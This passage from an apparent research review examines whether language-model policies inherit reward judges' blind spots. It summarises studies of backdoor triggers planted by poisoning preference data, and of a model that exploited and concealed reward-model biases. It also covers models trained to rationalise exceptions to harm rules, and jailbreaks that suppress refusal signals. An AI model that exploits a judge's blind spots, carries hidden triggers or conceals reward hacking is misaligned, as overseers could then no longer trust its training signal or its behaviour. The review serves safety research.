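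### Misleading the reward model and misleading the policy

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator. In some of the comparisons used to train a reward model, they added a secret trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful answer was marked as better. The reward model should prefer the more harmful answer when the trigger appears and judge normally otherwise. The table shows how often a seven-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher.

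| Corrupted share of comparisons | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Corrupting about 210 comparisons, or 0.5% of the total, was enough to mislead the reward model. Its accuracy on inputs without the trigger stayed the same, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the flaw.

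The policy was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained policies with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older method from which GRPO derives, and used a clean reward model to score their answers to 224 prompts. The policies learned the flaw only when at least 5% of the comparisons were corrupted. At or above that level, the trigger also produced harmful answers on prompts and topics that were not in the training data.

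The tenfold gap between 0.5% and 5% makes policies look more resistant to a bad judge than they are. At 0.5%, the reward model preferred the harmful answer in only 57% of triggered pairs, so it rewarded harm weakly at most. The step from 4% to 5% is better evidence of resistance, because at 4% the reward model had already nearly reversed the clean one's verdicts (an exact reversal would score about 27%), and the policy still did not learn the reversal.

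Corrupting more of the data strengthened the reward model's wrong rankings and also gave the policy more triggered prompts, because both stages of training used the same prompts. The 5% figure therefore depends on how many triggered prompts the policy was trained on as well as on the judge's errors. The number of triggered prompts does not fully explain the result, because two passes over data with 3% corruption passed on the flaw less strongly than one pass at 5%, even though the policy was trained on more triggered prompts in total. When the corrupted comparisons all concerned murder, one pass at 3% was enough to pass on the flaw, but it spread little to other kinds of harm.

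### The starting policy matters

In the mathematics experiments, exploitation depended partly on how often the policy already wrote the wrongly accepted answers. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something similar for harmful answers in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They corrupted the supervised training, the reward model or both, using one Llama and three Qwen models, and inspected the answers by hand.

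Corrupting 2% of the refusal examples in supervised training (about 90) made the models answer over 90% of triggered harmful requests. PPO with a clean reward model brought that rate close to zero. Corrupting 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect if the supervised training was clean. When both stages were corrupted, the rate rose sharply in the larger models but not in the smallest one.

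The paper is inconsistent about which model it used when only the reward model was corrupted, but a separate test on Llama supports the same conclusion. With 3% of comparisons corrupted and a different trigger for each stage, the reward model's trigger barely changed the policy's answers.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean training only deactivates the harmful behavior. Their main comparison does not show this, because the policies that kept the behavior had never been through clean preference training. In another experiment, they added a round of clean preference training after the supervised stage and before training with the corrupted reward model. Training with the corrupted model then did not bring the behavior back. A flawed judge seems to preserve existing harmful behavior more easily than it creates new harmful behavior.

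This does not fully agree with Rando and Tramèr, who report that their flaw also reached the policy when the supervised data were clean. The two studies used different models and training data. Sanderson and colleagues included 4,500 refusal examples, which may have made harmful answers rarer at the start.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a reward model, is far more vulnerable. When Sanderson and colleagues corrupted 1.5% of the comparisons, the model gave harmful answers to 92.8% of triggered requests, and at 2% it did so for all of them. *SAFER* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which 0.5% was enough. DPO is probably more vulnerable because it raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair, even if the policy would never have written it, whereas reinforcement learning reinforces only the policy's own answers.

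Sanderson and colleagues did not test GRPO because they regard it as a method that uses rule-based rewards and no preference labels. But safety training with GRPO often uses a learned judge, in which case it lacks the protection of rule-based rewards.

### A flaw that accompanies good answers

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) planted a harmless flaw, a bias toward the word "AI". They prepared a policy so that its better answers tended to contain the word and its worse ones tended not to. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, and in 0.12%, only the rejected answer did. A reward model trained on these pairs favored the answer with the word in 76.9% of new pairs whose content was otherwise similar.

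PPO with this reward model raised the share of the prepared policy's answers containing the word from 19.4% to nearly 100%. Reward models trained on the same preference data had a much smaller effect on policies without that preparation, raising the share from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. These figures come from the checkpoint whose answers GPT-4.1 rated best, so they may not show the largest increase.

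With the prepared policy, the word became more common even without a flawed judge. Hahm and colleagues took four outside reward models that preferred answers without the word when the content was similar, and had them pick the best of up to 16 answers from that policy. The picked answers contained the word more often when there were more candidates, because the answers with the word were better in other ways. An increase in a behavior during training is therefore weak evidence that the judge is biased towards it.

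### Extending a judge's errors to new cases

In the experiments described so far, the policy's training included the planted flaw itself. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model that lets researchers test whether a policy also exploits errors that its training never rewarded. The model exploited supposed biases of reward models and concealed that it did so, and four teams tried to find out what was wrong with it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

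The researchers first trained the model on invented documents claiming that reward models have 52 biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. They then sampled several answers to each prompt, instructing the model to exploit the biases for some of them. A classifier counted how many relevant biases each answer exploited, and this count was the reward. Finally, they used DPO to train the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to each prompt over the two lowest.

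The researchers held out five of the biases by removing every training example in which the classifier found one of them to be relevant or exploited. They then tested the model on 100 prompts for each held-out bias and for each of five biases used in training.

DPO increased exploitation of both the trained and the held-out biases. Supervised training on the high-scoring answers also increased exploitation of the trained biases, but it reduced exploitation of the held-out ones below the level after training on the documents alone.

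Some of this contrast may come from the filtering. If the classifier missed examples where a held-out bias was relevant but not exploited, supervised training would have taught the model not to exploit that bias. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so it learns nothing about the held-out bias from a pair in which neither answer exploits it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that supervised training in general keeps a judge's errors from spreading.

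Studies disagree on whether supervised training alone carries a planted flaw to new prompts. Rando and Tramèr found that it did not, even with 10% corrupted data, whereas Sanderson and colleagues found that it did with 2% of the refusals. Sanderson and colleagues paired each triggered request with a written harmful answer, while Rando and Tramèr used whichever answer an annotator had rejected, which may have been only slightly worse than the preferred one.

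Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for a common mechanism inside the model. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, they found one feature that was active when the model exploited several unrelated biases. The feature was also active on the documents describing those biases. The model may therefore have learned something like "do what reward models favor" and applied it to every bias it had read about. But the feature is also active on ordinary technical text, and the researchers did not test whether the exploitation stops when the feature is suppressed.

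A policy can thus extend a judge's errors to cases that were never rewarded, just as it might extend the judge's correct verdicts on harm. But the experiment made this unusually easy because the model had read a description of every held-out bias, which ordinary training does not provide. For example, a policy trained by a judge that misses harm in stories and encoded text would have to work out which other formats the judge misreads. Newer models may learn some of this from published research on reward models, but that research would seldom describe the particular judge used in training.

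Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the model on a new bias, which they described in a news article instead of in training documents. They checked whether the model followed the bias more often when the article attributed it to a reward model than when the article named someone else, such as an academic reviewer. On Llama, this difference grew only slightly with training, and the increase could be due to chance. On a similar model based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points.

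The replication also used DPO and a classifier's count, with no reward model that had the biases. The original experiment included reinforcement learning, but its model had also read about the biases first.

### Biases that nobody planted

Real reward models pick up unintended biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces some of them to artifacts in the preference data. Researchers can test whether such biases reach the policy by repairing the reward model and repeating the training.

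In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited a seven-billion-parameter reward model based on Mistral to make its score depend less on features such as length and flattery. They changed only the last layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a score. They then used GRPO to train two policies, one with the original reward model and one with the edited version, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers for unnecessary length and for sycophancy, meaning undue agreement with the user.

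| Policy | Reward model | Unnecessary length | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The two runs of each policy differed only in the reward model, so its biases probably caused most of the extra length and flattery. The effect on the policies was modest compared with the reward model's flaw. On test pairs in which style conflicts with human preference, the original reward model chose the answer people preferred only 20.3% of the time, and the edited one 56.1%. But those pairs are deliberately difficult, and the comparisons in training would have been easier.

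Reward models also inherit leanings from the language models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared how ten leading reward models scored one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love".

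To rule out differences in training data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both starting points on the same 77,000 comparisons. The gap narrowed early in training but did not close. Training on about 100,000 comparisons from another dataset largely removed it, but a gap remained between Qwen and the other two families. The researchers did not train any policies, so any effect on a policy's values is inferred from the reward models' scores. If the same holds for ideas of harm, a judge built on the same language model as the policy might share some of the policy's blind spots and fail to correct them.

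The evidence on dialect covers reward models and policies separately. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of bias against African American Language, notes that developers seldom document who labeled their preference data, so the labels may not represent all speakers. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) found that reward models scored isolated words used only in African American English higher than words used only in standard American English. On complete reasoning problems, though, some reward models penalized the dialect, depending on the task. Elle warns that such biases could spread to policies but did not test this. A preference that changes direction with context would not consistently train a policy toward or away from the dialect.

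Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested Llama 3 8B policies for dialect bias before and after training. They gave the model statements in the two dialects and compared the probabilities it assigned to personality traits and occupations for the speaker. In one version of the test, nearly every model they examined associated African American English with less prestigious jobs. Three kinds of preference training, including a reinforcement learning method with a reward model, left the overall pattern of these hidden associations almost unchanged, so the pattern probably came from pretraining. Barnhart and colleagues did not measure the reward model's dialect bias, so we cannot tell from their result whether the policy resisted a biased judge or the judge was not biased.

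## Whether a model's own understanding of harm reaches further than its judge

Language models are pretrained on a great deal of text about crime, injury and abuse, in many languages and styles, so a policy may recognize harm that a small guard classifier misses. Safety training could connect refusal to this knowledge. The policy would then learn a general rule from the judge's correct verdicts, and could apply it even where the judge fails. The judge would therefore limit safety training less than if the policy learned about harm only from its rewards.

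Whether that happens depends on what training links refusal to.

| Training links refusal to | Harmful requests in the blind spot | Harmless requests of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own recognition of harm | More refusals, if the policy recognizes the harm | Little change |
| Details specific to the harm that the judge caught | Little change | Little change |
| No particular content, so the policy refuses more in general | More refusals | More refusals |

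If refusal depends on whether the policy itself recognizes harm, it should spread to languages that the policy understands well, even if the judge does not understand them. It should spread to encoded requests only if the policy works out their meaning before it begins to answer. Training should also help against attacks that hide the harm from the judge but not from the policy.

### Internal signals for harm and refusal

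A model's activations are the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes and generates text. To find a signal for harm, researchers average the activations for many harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones. This difference is called a direction, and a prompt that scores high along it resembles the harmful set. Researchers can add the direction to the activations, or remove it, to test whether it influences the model's behavior.

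*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the prompt was harmful. At the end of the whole input, after the tokens that the chat format adds, they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse it, so the researchers used another test to tell the two apart. They asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". But in a discussion of the paper, the researchers explained that they counted "No" as a refusal word and that the refusal direction mostly makes such words more likely. The unchanged "No" is therefore weak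 evidence that the model still considered the request harmless. The switch to "Certainly" is harder to explain without a change in the model's judgment.

A detector that read the harm signal inside Qwen2 also caught requests that a dedicated classifier missed. On harmful requests disguised with persuasion, the detector was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. A Qwen2 policy with Llama Guard 3 as its judge would therefore contain information about these requests that the judge lacked.

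Refusal depends partly on such signals. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), removing a harm direction at the layer where the signal rose most steeply lowered the refusal rate from about 94% to about 60%. Removing it at an early or late layer lowered the rate by only 5 to 8 points. The model still refused most of the time after the strongest intervention, so its refusals must also have had other causes.

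Studies disagree on how separate a model's harm and refusal signals are. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), which examined a model in English and several Indian languages, found almost no similarity between the harm direction and the change that accompanies a refusal, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer. By contrast, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found harm and refusal directions whose similarity was 76% to 97% of the maximum the measurements allowed. Part of the disagreement may come from where in the model researchers measure. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and nearly unrelated in late ones.

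### Recognizing harm without refusing

When a judge misses harm, a model's internal harm signal helps only if it leads the model to refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested whether it does in three models and 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most online text, but only 43.9% in the six with the least, such as Burmese and Yoruba. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in those six languages.

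A harm direction computed from the ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages. Its AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some where a model refused few harmful requests. Removing the direction stopped nearly all refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, and adding it restored many refusals in low-resource languages. Harmful requests in those languages scored lower along the direction, so the signal may have been too weak to trigger a refusal.

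Aziz and colleagues measured activations at the final token, where the 2025 study found that activations reflect refusal more than harm. The direction they identified may therefore combine the two, but it still carried information about harm that the models did not act on.

All three models had gone through safety training. Their harm signal was also present in low-resource languages, but they refused only about half as often in those languages as in high-resource ones. Knowing that a request is harmful is therefore not enough for refusal to carry over fully to another language. It is unclear how much of the refusal in low-resource languages carried over from other languages, because the developers may have included some low-resource languages in training.

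Models also detect harm in requests they don't refuse in other settings. *Mood Matters* (2026) reports that refusals vary with the grammatical form of a request, while the internal signal for harmful intent stays stable. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* reports that models refused less often when requests went through software tools, although harm could still be read from their activations.

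It is less certain why models answer harmful requests that are encoded. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates cannot show whether a model failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and answered anyway. The first problem requires more or better safety data, and the second a stronger link between recognition and refusal. The researchers tried to distinguish the two with an internal detector but withdrew the attempt.

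Chua and colleagues found that one kind of attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact, another suppressed the harm signal, and a third suppressed both. The harm signal often returned while the model was writing its answer, after the model had begun to comply.

Chua and colleagues then trained models so that the harm and refusal signals appear together on harmful requests, in both the prompt and the answer. This cut the average attack success rate to between a quarter and a fifth of its original level in two models, without increasing over-refusal. The result suggests that strengthening the link between the two signals can help a model use what it already knows about harm. But the training also included written refusals, which may account for some of the gain.

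### Safety training in one language

Training in one language tests more directly whether refusal spreads. English-only training provides no signal in other languages, so it resembles training with a judge that cannot recognize harm in any of them.

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) used DPO on English examples and found that several multilingual models also produced less toxic text in other languages. The training carried over better where a model was better at matching sentences with their translations, which suggests that shared internal representations were responsible. However, the automated toxicity scorer supported only languages with moderate or large amounts of text, so the study could not test the languages where transfer is most doubtful.

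In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested refusals in 12 European languages. They started with copies of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, then used DPO to train them to prefer refusals to harmful answers. One run used 2,889 English examples and another 34,668 examples across all 12 languages. The table gives attack success rates.

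| Test language | 8B, before | 8B, English only | 8B, all languages | 70B, before | 70B, English only | 70B, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 81.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Spanish | 73.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Slovak | 62.1% | 3.6% | 9.2% | 72.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Slovenian | 58.2% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 73.3% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| Latvian | 53.9% | 6.2% | 8.9% | 57.3% | 7.5% | 1.1% |
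| Average of 12 | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 67.9% | 5.1% | 0.5% |

English-only training removed more than 90% of the harmful answers on average in both models. The larger model was still not reliably safe, since about one in five harmful requests in Slovenian worked. Krasnodębska and colleagues therefore conclude that English-only training is insufficient, but their results also show that its effect carried over strongly to languages it did not include.

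The starting models may have made this easier because they had learned to refuse in several languages before other developers removed the refusal direction. English training may have reactivated that old behavior. After English-only training, the smaller model often answered German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian prompts in a different language, so its English behavior carried over only partly.

General over-refusal is another possible explanation, because the preferred answer in the training data was always a refusal. The tests of ordinary use make blanket refusal unlikely, but they covered general knowledge and simple writing tasks, not harmless requests that sound alarming. The harm categories were also the same in every language, so the experiment did not test transfer to a new kind of harm.

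Transfer was much weaker in the opposite direction. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the smaller model only in Latvian, attacks in English still succeeded 35% of the time. One reason may be that models represent harm more strongly in English. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the harm signal was about 1.5 to 1.7 times as strong in English as in the Indian languages.

### Training with programs that cannot recognize harm

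In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026), OpenAI used judges that were even less connected to refusing harm. The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini with short Python programs as judges, most of which had nothing to do with harm. They wanted to teach the model the instruction hierarchy, OpenAI's ranking of instructions by how far the model should trust their source: system messages first, then messages from the application's developer, then the user's messages, then text returned by tools.

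Each training task contains a high-priority rule, a slot for a lower-priority message meant to make the model break that rule, and a program that checks the answer. For example, the rule might require a certain data format, ban a list of words or protect a four-digit PIN. An attacker model without safety guardrails writes a message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it based on the program's result. The model being trained then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning makes answers that pass the check more likely.

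Guo and colleagues left out jailbreaks because a program cannot grade them objectively. A few tasks involve content rules, such as those against swearing, adult material or personal information. Others present harmless requests that look forbidden and count a refusal as a failure. Without these tasks, the average score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

The trained model, GPT-5-Mini-R, followed the hierarchy more reliably. Its average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attacks as they went. The share of tasks on which the model withstood their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, even though they made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original. But these tasks were of the same types as those in training, such as protecting a PIN, so the increase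 doesn't show how the model handles harmful requests.

The evidence about harm comes from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult safety-related conversations. The researchers wrote a safety policy for each category of harm and put it in the system message. Unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, even though training had not rewarded the model for handling such conversations safely. The model remained about as helpful.

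GPT-5-Mini-R may have become better at applying its own concept of harm, or it may have learned to obey whatever rule the system message contains, which in this test was a safety rule. The set-up favors the second explanation, because training rewarded obeying the higher-priority message. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) also describes the gain as "safety steerability", meaning better responses to safety rules in the system prompt. Guo and colleagues do not claim that the model became safer without such a rule.

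Obeying a safety policy still takes some understanding of harm. A policy on harassment cannot list every harassing request, so the model has to recognize which requests the policy covers. GPT-5-Mini must have gained most of that ability during pretraining or earlier safety training. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can improve behavior on harm that its judges cannot score, at least when the model is given a written policy on what to avoid.

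The model also became better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in text from tools, with no change to the system message. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on an internal test and from 88% to 91% on a public one, so the effects of training extended beyond its simple tasks. However, resisting such instructions requires the model to distrust tool text, which it can do without judging whether a request is harmful.

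Two further tests could help show whether a model is following a policy or using its own concept of harm. Researchers could give both models harmful requests without a safety policy, and they could write a policy that bans a harmless topic. If GPT-5-Mini-R improved only when given a policy, and followed the arbitrary ban as well as the safety rules, its own concept of harm would explain little of the gain.

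### Students that outperform weaker supervisors

A policy that learns to refuse harm its judge misses would be an example of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained by a weaker one outperforms it. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual experiment in 2023. A small model, the teacher, labels examples, and a larger model, the student, trains only on those labels. Researchers then compare both with a ceiling model, which is the same size as the student but trains on correct labels. The share of the possible improvement that the student achieves is

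$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

where each term is a model's accuracy. Students often outperform their teachers, but most studies test them on data similar to their training examples. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested students on different datasets. Their models were reward models, with teachers of one to two billion parameters and students of eight billion. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and trained on one dataset at a time.

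On harmlessness, students trained in the standard way beat their teachers in 11 of 12 tests on datasets they had not trained on and tied in the twelfth, but the largest gain was only 2.65 points. Across helpfulness and harmlessness, the students fell an average of 1.0 point short of the ceiling on the dataset they had trained on and 6.4 points short on the others.

The weak labels accounted for only 1.15 of those 6.4 points. Most of the shortfall remained when students trained on correct labels from the same limited dataset, so narrow training data caused more of it in this experiment than the weak teacher did. Missing prompts can similarly limit a policy even when its judge is accurate.

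Le and colleagues also tried keeping the student's activations close to the pretrained model's. This reduced the average shortfall on other datasets to 5.45 points, and the part due to weak labels to 0.23 points. The improvement fits the idea that narrow training can damage useful knowledge from pretraining, although the method did not help on every pair of datasets.

The students in this study were judges, and a policy might learn differently from the same errors. The teachers' mistakes may also have been less consistent than those of a judge with a blind spot. In the factual-question experiments described earlier, a judge's errors spread to new questions only when they affected a whole kind of question. A judge that always passes one kind of harm could likewise teach its policy to make an exception for that kind.

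### When rewards teach an exception

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, deliberately trained such an exception. They started with gpt-oss-20b, which gave no harmful answers to direct requests from the StrongREJECT test. During reinforcement learning, each request appeared once as written and once as a mathematics problem. A judge rewarded helpful answers to the mathematical versions, even harmful ones, but harmful answers to the direct versions lost reward.

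After 60 steps, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new harmful requests in mathematical form, up from 8%. The rate also rose somewhat for requests written as code, but barely for stories or direct requests. The model learned an exception for one format while still refusing direct requests.

Khursheed and colleagues also trained models on a written constitution with a rule against causing harm. These models learned the exception more slowly, reaching 60% after 60 steps, but caught up with the original model by step 120. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm learned the exception about as slowly, so the rule does not explain the delay.

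Before 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models argued in their reasoning that their rules did not apply, for example because a weapon was small. The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. Reminding the models of their constitution did not restore the earlier refusal rate. A model can therefore keep some knowledge of a rule against harm and still learn to argue that the rule does not apply.

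But Khursheed and colleagues rewarded compliance, which is worse than simply missing harm, because a judge that misses harm gives the harmful answer and the refusal the same score. Half of each training batch also used the mathematical format. The closest match in ordinary safety training is the case described earlier, in which a harmful answer that the judge misses also earns a helpfulness bonus.

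### An experiment that would decide the question

No published experiment cleanly separates these possibilities. Missed harm fell in most of the Jev runs, for example, but the judge's small differences in score may have taught the policy to avoid it. A better test would remove one category of harm from the judge while keeping its prompts in training. Researchers could do this by overriding the reward in a set of otherwise identical runs:

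| Run | Prompts in the chosen category | Rewards in that category |
|---|---|---|
| Full judge | Kept | Harmful answers score below refusals |
| Blind judge | Kept | Every answer gets the same reward |
| Partly blind judge | Kept | Harmful answers in one style score the same as refusals, and others score lower |
| No prompts | Removed | None |

The blind judge provides no training signal in the chosen category, so training with it should produce nearly the same model as training without that category's prompts, apart from the effects of the drift penalty and the number of useful updates. Any rise in refusals in that category must come from training on other categories. The run with the partly blind judge tests the counterargument, because that judge can give responses whose harm it misses a higher reward than the group's average.

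The starting policy should recognize the chosen harm but rarely refuse it, so an assistant trained only to be helpful would be a good choice. A model that has already had safety training could just return to refusals it learned earlier. Before the reinforcement learning runs, researchers could check that an internal harm signal separates harmful requests in that category from harmless ones on the same topic.

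They would then test each policy on new harmful and harmless requests and have people label the answers. Harmful answers need a separate count from refusals, because a policy can also respond safely without refusing. The share of the full judge's effect that appears without its help is

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{R_{\text{blind}} - R_{\text{start}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{start}}}$$

where $R$ is the refusal rate on harmful requests in the chosen category. Suppose the policy starts at 20% and reaches 95% with the full judge and 65% with the blind judge. Transfer would be 0.6. If refusals of harmless requests on the same topic stayed at 5%, the policy would probably have applied its own concept of harm. If they rose to 50%, most of the increase could be general over-refusal.

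The partly blind run should be compared with the blind one. If harmful answers in the style the judge misses became more common than in the blind run, the judge's mixed verdicts would have taught the model to treat that style as an exception. If they became less common, their similarity to the answers the judge caught would have outweighed the reward for the harm it missed.

Harm categories may share different amounts of their harm signal, so testing one category would not be enough. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) computed a harm direction for each of 11 categories in three models, then subtracted the part it shared with a general harm direction. Adding the remainder to harmless requests often made the models classify them as harmful for hate and adult content, but had little effect for several other categories.

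Refusal might therefore spread more easily to categories that rely mainly on the shared signal. But Park and colleagues found that the category-specific parts usually strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, which could help refusal spread to the other categories too. In the supervised experiment in *TRIDENT*, however, training on two categories weakened protection in the other twelve.

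Researchers could use the same full-judge run for every category. With three categories and three random seeds, the design would need 30 runs, compared with 23 in Lee and colleagues' study. Researchers could also repeat the design with a language or format in place of a category. In that case, the policy is more likely to understand harm that its judge cannot read.

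## Combining judges and calling in stronger ones

It is unclear how much a policy's own understanding of harm can make up for its judge's misses, so developers also try to reduce those misses. They can use several judges, so that one may catch harm that another misses. How well this works depends on how they combine the verdicts and how often the judges miss the same harm.

### Rules for combining verdicts

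Under the strictest rule, an answer counts as harmful if any judge flags it. Only harm that every judge misses gets through, but a false alarm from any judge also counts. A majority vote can reduce both kinds of error, although two judges that miss the same kind of harm will outvote a third that catches it.

Suppose three judges each miss 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. The table compares the case in which their errors are unrelated with one in which half of each judge's errors are common to all three.

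| Rule | Missed harm, unrelated errors | Missed harm, half shared | False alarms, unrelated errors | False alarms, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Harmful if any judge flags it | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27.1% | 19.2% |

When the judges share errors, the strict rule misses 50 times as much harm as it would if their errors were unrelated, and its false-alarm rate is still high.

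Averaging the judges' verdicts keeps information that a majority vote discards. Suppose a group contains six refusals and two harmful answers, and all three judges flag the first harmful answer but only one flags the second. Under a majority vote, the second harmful answer earns the same reward as a refusal, and its advantage is +0.38. If the reward is the average verdict, that answer's reward is two thirds and its advantage is −0.50, so training discourages it.

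Developers can also give each judge one kind of harm to look for, such as self-harm or hate speech. Each judge can then follow more detailed instructions, but harm that no judge is assigned to look for may go unflagged. False alarms also add up if one flag is enough to mark an answer as harmful. Ten judges that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless answers would together flag 18% of them, if their errors were independent.

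All these rules need a verdict from every judge on every answer. In a run the size of Lee and colleagues', three judges would have to give 230,400 verdicts. Letting one judge handle most answers and sending only the uncertain ones to a stronger judge requires fewer verdicts.

### Why shared errors matter

If two judges miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the harmful answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

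$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

In the test described earlier, Jev confidently passed 11.2% of the harmful answers and Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 10.9%. If their errors had been independent, about 1.2% of the answers would have been missed by both. But Llama Guard 3 also missed half of the answers that Jev missed, so the overlap was 5.6%, a correlation of about 0.45. Adding Llama Guard 3 to Jev would therefore halve the confident misses instead of removing nine tenths of them.

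For larger panels, researchers convert the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between $n$ judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, they would have produced fewer than one such case. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

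*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included a test on 300 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 71% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.60 and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Five small open models averaged 65% individually and reached 69% together. A panel combining these five with six leading models did best, at 71.3%, but it judged only about ten more pairs correctly than the three-model vote.

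As in Jev's test, wrong reference labels may explain some of the measured correlation. Randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the open models. But leading models made far fewer errors on the study's other main test, so a few wrong labels could explain more of their apparent overlap there.

The average correlation can also hide a blind spot that only some judges share. Hossain and colleagues changed the reference labels so that more of the errors fell where one group of judges tended to agree. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but its majority decisions became less accurate.

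Comparing judges with each other reveals only the errors they do not fully share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that accurate scores can be identical to the scores of worse answers that every judge overrates by the same amount. This fits the earlier finding that safety judges can be nearly unanimous and wrong. Developers need outside evidence, such as human labels, to find shared errors.

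### Reward-model ensembles

Researchers first studied combined judges as a defense against policies that exploit a single reward model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models from the same pretrained model and on the same data, changing only the random seed. A larger reward model stood in for human judgment. The researchers compared three ways of combining the five scores, which were taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average.

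All three methods improved the final result by about 30% over a single reward model when used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. With a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong, the improvement rose to about 75%, but averaging the scores was still open to exploitation. In reinforcement learning, the other two, more cautious methods reduced exploitation, and adding a small drift penalty prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the policy noticeably worse.

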